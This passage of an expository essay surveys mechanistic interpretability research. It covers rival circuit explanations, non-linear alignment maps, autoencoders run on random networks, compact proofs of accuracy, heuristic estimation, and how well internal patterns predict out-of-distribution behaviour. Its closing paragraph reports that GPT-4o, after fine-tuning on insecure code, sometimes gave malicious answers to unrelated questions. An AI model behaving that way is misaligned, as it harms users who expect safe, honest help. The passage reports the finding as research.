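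The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are many algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answers 1 if either holds. When only one input is 1, the second algorithm's intermediate results depend on which input it is, but the first's do not. Yet both algorithms reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Méloux and colleagues tested only these two and found 159 perfect ways to match them to units in the network.

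Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Under 2 per cent of the networks had only one valid match with an algorithm, and none had only one circuit with only one interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of gates a network was trained to compute from one to four, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large language models have many more units than these networks, but they also perform far more tasks, and it is unclear which difference matters more. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone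 contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

The first strategy also used a weak test, because a circuit that gives the right answers by itself may not be the one the full network relies on, just as A alone could produce the right output in the OR network. But this doesn't account for the results of the second strategy, which intervened on the full network.

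### Matching an algorithm to a network that cannot do the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal abstraction rules out almost nothing if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main one is that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. A complex enough map can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables and use them as its new coordinates. After a swap, the map converts the coordinates back into activations that make the network give the required answer. This step assumes that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can, that the network has enough units in the right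 order to hold the variables, and that it performs the task correctly.

In this construction the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve enough information about the input. Sutter and colleagues tested this with Pythia models of between 31 million and 410 million weights. For indirect object identification, they used an algorithm whose one intermediate variable is the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The experiment therefore succeeded without the theorem's last assumption.

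The proof no longer works if the map is restricted to linear functions. In these experiments, a linear map could only rotate or reflect the activations, so it could not calculate the algorithm's variables from scratch. On the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map gave nearly perfect matches from the start. Linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. This looks like the right result, but the test assumes that networks represent variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some variables are not represented this way, and a linear test could miss an algorithm that uses them. Even linear maps sometimes gave a higher accuracy than the network had on the task, so they may also perform some of the computation.

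Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that differ more from those used to find it. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues found the map with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on the new ones too. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists for the inputs it covers, not that anyone could learn it from examples. On the task with pairs of objects, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent even with a non-linear map, apparently because the map was too small.

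### Interpretable features in a random network

Random networks also provide a control for sparse autoencoders. A language model usually labels an autoencoder feature by writing a description based on texts where the feature is active. To score the description, researchers mark words in other texts and ask a language model whether the feature was active on them. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

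In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with versions that had random weights. In one version, they redrew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of each set of weights. As another control, they gave the trained model random numbers in place of its words, with new numbers each time a word appeared.

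In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the scores for the meaningless inputs stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with an earlier study in which these scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The autoencoder's reconstruction accuracy was also often similar for trained and random models.

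A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Autoencoders probably score well on random networks because those networks still pass on information about which word they received. Even if the network was never trained, an autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday", which is easy to describe and may be described correctly.

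But the results don't imply that all features of trained models are of this kind. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented something more abstract, while those in the random models still responded to only one word or a few. The average scores didn't show this difference. The scores also measure only whether we can predict when a feature is active, so the comparison doesn't bear on experiments that change a feature and observe the effect on the output.

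### Whether the rivals matter

One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that we may not need a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which refer to different quantities but give the same predictions. If all 85 XOR circuits predict the same outputs, someone who only wants to predict those outputs can use any of them.

This answers the objection only for purposes on which the rivals agree. The two duplicate units in the OR network predict its output equally well, but an engineer who removed only A would not stop the network from outputting "cow". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* about the proposal to judge interpretability by success on practical test tasks. Success on such a task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would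 do as well on that task but fail elsewhere.

An explanation that passes a test of faithfulness also may not be useful for prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave AI agents tools for reading a language model's activations and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its output. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. If we accept rival explanations because they predict well, we have to measure how well they predict. Requiring explanations to predict well does help against Sutter and colleagues' objection, since the map that failed on new names would not meet that standard.

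### When two interpretations are the same

Some of the rivals may be the same explanation in different forms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It also proposes a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is.

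They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation the same. They then measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks have the same interpretation, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. In each of n rounds, they make this comparison once for each network and count how often the network's own variant is closer. If the total count is s, the score is

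$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 0 if a network's own variant is always closer (s = 2n) and 1 if it is closer half the time (s = n).

Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and produced 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. They also compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

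This makes it possible to say when a finding about one network should carry over to another. It helps less with the XOR network, where the conflicting algorithms all matched a single network and someone still has to choose between them. The method also needs a correct circuit, because otherwise the variants may not keep the same interpretation. The comparison must also be linear. If any transformation were allowed, any two networks that give different activations to different inputs would count as similar, which is the problem Sutter and colleagues found in alignment maps.

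### Claiming only what the test supports

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state what quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence. They distinguish three kinds of claim. An associational claim might be that a unit is active when a photograph contains grass. An interventional claim would be that changing the unit changes the output on average, and a counterfactual claim would be that the output for a particular photograph would have been different without the unit. Evidence for one kind of claim is not enough to establish the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, which they attributed partly to the field's unsettled vocabulary.

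Their most useful suggestion is to look for conditions under which only one explanation fits, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which the features are listed. For sparse autoencoders, low reconstruction error and few active features are not enough, because many different lists of features can do equally well on both. One alternative is to train on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts but not others. If the pairs vary enough, the method provably separates the concepts, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them. Similarly, if grass and sky always appear together in the original photographs, scrubbing on those photographs cannot show which of them a unit detects, but a few photographs of grass without sky could.

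This answers Heap and colleagues' results well, since it replaces an average score with a condition that researchers can check in the data. It only partly answers Sutter and colleagues. Researchers can make clear that their result depends on assuming linear representations, but that does not make the assumption true. For Méloux and colleagues' networks, it would mean reporting all the circuits that pass and claiming only what they have in common.

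How much we have to settle depends on the claim. Finding a group of directions that together represent a concept may be enough to steer a model's output, but editing a single fact requires telling the individual directions apart. In the OR network, patching A gives good evidence that A can produce the output "cow". But to claim that A is the network's grass detector, we would also have to rule out B, and patching B gives exactly the same result.

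## Explanations measured by the proofs they make possible

If A were the grass detector in the OR network and B made no difference, the network would do equally well whatever B's value. We can check this by giving B its worst possible value. On a photograph of a beach that value is 1, which turns the output to "cow", so the claim about A guarantees nothing about photographs without grass. The claim that both units detect grass is a better explanation because it lets us prove that the network outputs "cow" exactly when there is grass.

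In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some number. The researcher assumes the worst about every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover. A good explanation should make the proof short and the proven accuracy high.

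### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences of four numbers, and each transformer trained on less than 2.5 per cent of them. Their average accuracy over all the sequences was 99.92 per cent.

One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every sequence. This gives the exact figure without requiring any understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

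The networks have a single attention head and no layer of hidden units. The head divides its attention among the four numbers and copies the ones it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. On average, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is five higher than another gets nearly 500 times as much. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

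Each shorter proof combines a general theorem with a calculation on one network's weights, and its length is roughly the number of operations in the calculation. One proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. If we fix the largest number and the last one, a wrong answer's score is raised most when the remaining positions all hold copies of whichever number raises it most. We can therefore show that a network is right on 10, 50, 30, 20 by checking simpler sequences such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20. These contain at most three different numbers, so there are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

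Still shorter proofs, called subcubic, rely on how the attention works. Since attention depends mostly on a number's size, these proofs can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. They count the network as wrong whenever the second-largest number is too close to the largest.

Assuming the worst about two parts separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the largest number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives zero. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of the number both parts depend on from one part to the other before finding the worst cases.

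| Proof | Operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Subcubic, with the averaging step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. The shorter proofs also used more of the mechanism, so across all the strategies greater understanding was associated with lower proven accuracy. They explain that a more compressed description usually leaves more out. The relation was reversed within one type of proof, which treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. These proofs gave tighter bounds for networks in which that assumption was closer to the truth.

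### A guarantee without sampling

A statistical bound relies on a random sample of data and has some chance of being wrong. Gross and colleagues' proofs concern one trained network and a stated set of inputs, so they hold regardless of how the training data was chosen. The proofs also cover separate groups of sequences, so one can calculate a bound for a different mixture of the same sequences. However, Gross and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and leave the rounding that computers introduce to future work.

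Testing is still a better way to find out how accurate a network is. If one of these networks got 99.92 per cent of 10,000 random sequences right, we could be 99 per cent confident that its true accuracy was at least 98.4 per cent. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.31 per cent or more. That would allow about 787,000 wrong answers, but the networks actually make about 13,400 on average. The proofs are more useful for testing the explanation, because the accuracy they fail to prove measures what the explanation doesn't cover.

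### Small errors that add up

Much of the missing accuracy comes from small errors. The explanation of attention is only approximate and ignores many small irregularities in the weights. If 10,000 of them each change a score by 0.01 in a random direction, the total change is typically about 1. A proof that uses no information about their directions has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives 100.

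Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a one-layer network. Attention depends on the product of several tables of weights, and a simple approximation to that product had only a small error. When they approximated each table separately, which takes less computation, the proven limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, it will be much harder to prove anything about deeper networks.

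The proofs scaled well to longer sequences. For the task of finding the largest of 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent. But the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, has about 125 trillion combinations of three tokens. Gross and colleagues leave open whether the approach can work for large models. They argue that proving things about a network is hard largely because understanding it is hard.

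### A hidden layer that adds up rectangles

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks with hidden units, using pizza networks that add modulo 59. Earlier researchers had established what the hidden layer computes by running it on every pair, the equivalent of the 140 trillion operations. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the layer computes it.

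They found that each unit's incoming weights contain a wave shifted by some angle φ, and that its outgoing weights contain a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with a row of thin rectangles, one for each unit. With infinitely many units the sum would become an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\left(0, \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right)\cos(wc+2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

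Here w is 2πk/p, as before, and the right-hand side is the Fourier score for the answer c. This is how a layer that can only compute sums and set negative ones to zero gets the angle of a + b from half that angle.

To test the explanation, Yip and colleagues proved a limit on the difference between the rectangles and the integral. The curve is never steeper than 2, so it can't move far from the top of a narrow rectangle. The calculation goes through the units once and doesn't run the network on any pairs. For the four frequencies of their main network, the proven limit on the error was between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size, while the actual error was between 3 and 5 per cent. The limit is loose because it adds up the errors of all the rectangles, although overestimates in some places partly cancel underestimates in others. Yip and colleagues could not find a way to account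 for the cancelling that took little computation.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every unit had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. These networks used 358 frequencies between them, and for 295 of those the measured errors were all below 10 per cent. The median proven limit in these cases was 40 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a naive bound.

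The analysis also cleared up a puzzle about the clock and the pizza. The pizza formula accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in the main network's scores, but the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent, even though the network had the constant attention that produces pizzas. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

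$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza score is zero for every answer. But cos w(a − b) is then −1, so the extra term favours the right answer at full strength.

### Estimating instead of proving

We could avoid the worst case by assuming that small errors are unrelated unless we have a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' work, has tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a simple rule. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we should estimate the probability of both by multiplying:

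$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

In the OR network, each unit is 0 for half the photographs. If we presume that the units are independent, we estimate that both are 0 for a quarter of the photographs, so the network outputs "cow" for 75 per cent. If we then learn that both units detect grass, we revise the estimate to 50 per cent, which is correct.

Christiano and colleagues use prime numbers as their example. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime, so we would guess that x and x + 2 are both prime for about one x in 85. The same reasoning badly overestimates how often x and x + 1 are both prime, because one of any two neighbours is even. For x and x + 2 the estimate is too low, because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Nobody has proved that there are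 infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate gives a good reason to expect it.

A program that checks proofs gives no verdict on a claim until it receives a valid proof. Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that always gives a best estimate and revises it as people supply arguments. Among other things, its estimates should respect proofs and shouldn't depend on the order of the arguments. They knew of no estimator that met all their conditions. They don't expect every valid argument to improve an estimate. If two corrections of +10 and −10 cancel, applying only one of them moves the estimate further from the truth. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

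### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. Researchers have fully explained only the very smallest. *AlgZoo* defines an explanation as an estimate of a network's loss or accuracy deduced from the network's structure, without generalising from test results. It compares the estimate's accuracy with that of random testing that uses the same amount of computation.

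They also count, in bits, how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking a fact that had an even chance of being true adds 1 bit, and checking one that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. They then add any remaining surprise at the network's accuracy. They claim full understanding if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training needed to find the network.

The networks they studied most read a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. The difference between its two scores always has the form

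$$a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

where both coefficients are positive and their values depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the network is right as long as a particular coefficient is the larger. The other two contain pairs with x₀ and x₁ almost equal, so the coefficients have to be nearly equal as well, and they match to about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to be as precise. The explanation costs about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the four easy regions and 22 for the two close matches. They think training plausibly needed about that much selection.

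The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so this method soon fails. For a network with 32 weights that reads three numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to shorten the work. Their estimate roughly matched the results of random testing, and they think they more or less understand the network.

The researchers have not managed this for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Several of its 16 hidden units track the largest number seen so far with one position left out. This is useful because a unit that leaves out the largest number tracks the second largest. The researchers used the idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own, and they had no way to deal with the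 errors in their approximations. They would consider it a major breakthrough to produce an estimate as good as random testing for this network or most of the larger ones.

Untrained networks are easier to analyse. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it. The method follows an approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer, starting with a bell curve and correcting for the main departures from it. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of running the network on random inputs, with less than a hundredth of the operations. In a trained network, departures that the method ignores can become important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests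 giving the method advice about which departures to track and updating that advice at every training step, but nobody has yet made this work in general.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the organisation in 2026, describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he thinks is less likely than not. The 432-weight network is evidence against the second bet, since gradient descent produced it easily and several researchers have failed to explain it. The evidence is weak because they worked mostly by hand, and Christiano hopes to search for explanations automatically.

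### Whether a short proof is an explanation

If we measure explanations by the proofs they make possible, a complete list of the weights no longer counts as a good explanation. If the list is all we have, we must run the network on every input to prove what it does, so the proof is as long as it can be. The measure should also help with Sutter and colleagues' objection to causal abstraction. If a complicated alignment map carries out the algorithm itself, a proof that uses the map has to include the map's calculations and will be long.

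Proof length and tightness don't always allow us to choose between explanations. We have no rule for weighing one against the other, so we can't say whether 95 per cent in 34 million operations shows more understanding than 70 per cent in 2 million. The cubic proof gets its higher figure mainly from a theorem about all networks with this architecture, and uses little of what this particular network learned. When there are few possible inputs, running the network on all of them is already a short proof. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network has only four, so proof length can hardly separate the rival interpretations.

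We can also understand something without a short proof. Someone who knows that the units in a pizza network act as rectangles under a curve understands why the layer works, even though the proven limit on the error is far higher than the measured error. Hilton, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argues that a reason doesn't have to be a proof, and cites the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument. Most people would say that we understand why twin primes, which differ by two, keep turning up, although we can't prove that they always will.

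An accurate estimate is therefore closer than a proof to what people usually mean by an explanation, but it is also easier to get by luck. The Alignment Research Center deals with this by averaging a method's errors over many networks. Its standard is stricter than ordinary usage because it requires an estimate. Researchers who can name several features of the 432-weight network, and build a better one from the same idea, have surely explained part of it even without estimating its accuracy. The standard is also looser, since a program could meet it by producing excellent estimates through steps that no human could follow. The Alignment Research Center accepts this, and says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for its approach.

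Both standards need a mathematical definition of the inputs and the right answers. We have one for finding the largest of four numbers, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* mentions board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as other cases. Recognising cows in photographs has no such definition, so a proof could show that a network outputs "cow" whenever certain patterns of pixels occur, but not that it is usually right.

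## Whether looking inside predicts behaviour on new kinds of input

The bracket networks could fit their training data either by counting brackets or by checking that they nest. The string ")(" passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. An explanation of why a network does well on familiar strings should let us predict its output for ")(".

### Reading the rule from familiar strings

Li and colleagues gave their 270 bracket networks this test. In training, each network made five passes through 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Half the strings passed both rules and half failed both. The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three settings of weight decay. The researchers trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, varying the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested every network on 1,000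 strings that pass the counting rule but fail the nesting rule.

Sixty-six networks accepted all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of those networks had only one layer. Twenty-eight networks rejected at least 90 per cent of the strings, but only three rejected them all.

To predict these results, Li and colleagues looked at how the networks processed strings of the familiar kind. Each network gives its answer at a marker at the end of the string, so they measured how much attention each head gave to each bracket from that marker. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, as at the third and fourth brackets of "()))". A head tracks these violations if it gives all of them more attention than any other bracket, or all of them less. For example, it might give the two violations in "()))" 0.3 and 0.4 of its attention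 and the other two brackets 0.05 and 0.1. The researchers predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule on strings of the new kind if it had a head that tracked violations in at least 80 per cent of the relevant strings.

No one-layer network had such a head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that rejected this many, probably because a network can also check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly.

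Li and colleagues also tested whether they needed to look inside the networks. They scored each method by its chance of ranking a random network that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. On networks held back for testing, the attention heads scored 0.85, but a method that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95. When the researchers held back every network with a particular depth and weight decay, those three settings alone scored 0.54 and the heads scored 0.73. Looking inside was therefore most useful for new settings, although the heads were also informative among networks with the same settings.

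The second task was to turn statements into questions. Moving the main auxiliary verb to the front turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into the correct question, "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?". In the training sentences the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules worked. Li and colleagues analysed 79 language models that differed essentially only in random seed and data order. They looked for an early head that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences.

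Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head. The reported figures imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, compared with about 8 of the other 20. The head is clearly informative, but predictions based on it would have been right for about 57 models, compared with about 53 for predicting that every model would move the main auxiliary.

### A predictive sign that is not a cause

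To test whether the networks relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On new strings, accuracy often changed a lot, and whether it rose or fell depended on the type of head.

Some heads always attended to violations. A more common type did so only if the last bracket was itself a violation, and otherwise attended to the remaining brackets. The new strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the last bracket is never a violation, and heads of the common type attended to the wrong brackets for detecting bad nesting. Flattening the attention made networks with the first type of head follow the nesting rule less, but made networks with the common type follow it more. The common type was about as good a sign that a network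 followed the nesting rule as the first type was, even though it made the network follow the rule less.

This result, however, depends on classifying heads by what they do on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that looked like the common type on familiar strings attended consistently to violations on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead classified heads by what they did on familiar strings, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. The sign a researcher could have seen in advance therefore conflicted less with the mechanism than the main result suggests. In the question task, removing the predictive heads changed the models' use of the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads predicted the rule without noticeably helping or hindering it.

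A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm, because low air pressure causes both. Training could likewise cause both the heads and the behaviour they predict. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on new strings.

The experiment shows that an internal pattern can predict behaviour well without causing it. This is compatible with the view that only causal accounts explain. By Woodward's standard, the barometer reading doesn't explain the storm, and a head that makes a network more likely to accept ")(" doesn't explain why the network rejects it. Li and colleagues are satisfied with prediction. Philosophers call this position instrumentalism, the view that a scientific concept is worth using if it helps us predict what we observe, whether or not it picks out a real mechanism.

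A sign that is only a by-product of the rule may stop working when conditions change. If engineers trained networks that learned nesting without the by-product, the heads would no longer reveal the rule, and we couldn't tell from the heads alone that the sign had failed. The fall from 0.85 to 0.73 on untried settings may be a mild case of this. But a causal test on familiar data has a similar weakness. Across the bracket networks, the effect of flattening attention on familiar strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on new ones (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

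### Checking whether the usual mechanism is at work

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that only features a network uses can reliably predict its behaviour. They studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, judging whether a price fell within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions and following an instruction. For each task they made two changes to the input that should not affect the answer but that lowered the model's accuracy, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They then tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

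Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions, which copy the value of a variable from one run of the model into another. In the John and Mary example, the variable is whether the name to output comes first or second. Suppose the model reads a new sentence, with names from another language, and outputs the name that comes first. The researchers copy the variable's value from that run into runs on familiar sentences that the model gets right. If the model now outputs the first name in those sentences too, its answer to the new sentence probably came from its usual mechanism, so they predict that this answer is right.

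They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own output, and with a simple classifier trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, using the version of each method with the highest reported score.

| Task and change | Confidence | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
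|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| John and Mary, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

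Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest on the tasks whose mechanisms researchers understood best. On multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, researchers knew little beyond how a model selects an option, and the method did little better than using the model's confidence.

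The choice of activations also matters. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the activations that hold the causal variable, its score on names from another language rose from 0.607 to 0.806. But some activations in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted poorly. The model probably computes the variables in those activations correctly whether or not its final answer is right, so they can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

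The findings of Huang and colleagues conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to. Li and colleagues compared networks that differed as a result of training, so a by-product of training could indicate which rule a network had learned. Huang and colleagues compared answers from one model with fixed weights, so the same heads were present for every answer and their presence alone couldn't be used to tell the answers apart.

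Li and colleagues looked only at familiar strings, then predicted what a network would do with strings it had not yet processed. Huang and colleagues need the new input, because they read the variable while the model processes it. With their method, an engineer could warn a user not to trust a particular answer, but could not predict how the model would handle a kind of input that nobody had supplied. Their changes also left the task the same, so they did not test a case like ")(", where two rules that agreed in training give different answers.

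### What a simplified model leaves out

An explanation is simpler than the network it explains, and what it leaves out may matter only on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), before either of these attempts at prediction. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head weights parts of its input by comparing lists of numbers called keys and queries. Researchers often study these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. Friedman and colleagues simplified their networks in this way and compared them with the originals.

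With only four directions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the two often differed, and the original was still almost always right. Anyone who used the simplified network to predict the original's behaviour would therefore have underestimated its accuracy on new arrangements.

Another simplification gave all of a head's attention to the bracket it already attended to most. The simplified network matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75 per cent of those predictions right and the simplified network did slightly better, so a forecast based on the simplified network would have been too optimistic.

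Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less closely when the code was in JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that seemed to be an induction head, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. After they simplified it, the network's predictions for repeated words agreed with the original's 75 per cent of the time on Java, and as little as 61 per cent on the other languages.

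A feature can be essential on difficult inputs while accounting for little of the variation in the activations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example in which a network was trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions in which the activations varied most preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature but left accuracy at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

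Researchers can reduce this risk if they choose directions by their effect on the output, as Huang and colleagues did, rather than by how much they vary. But they still have to measure that effect on some set of inputs, and the bracket networks show that a component's effect can change when the inputs do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also leave open how a language model will behave on new kinds of input. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already learned to behave as a helpful assistant, by training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had security flaws. Both "write insecure code" and "be malicious" fit these examples. The model sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

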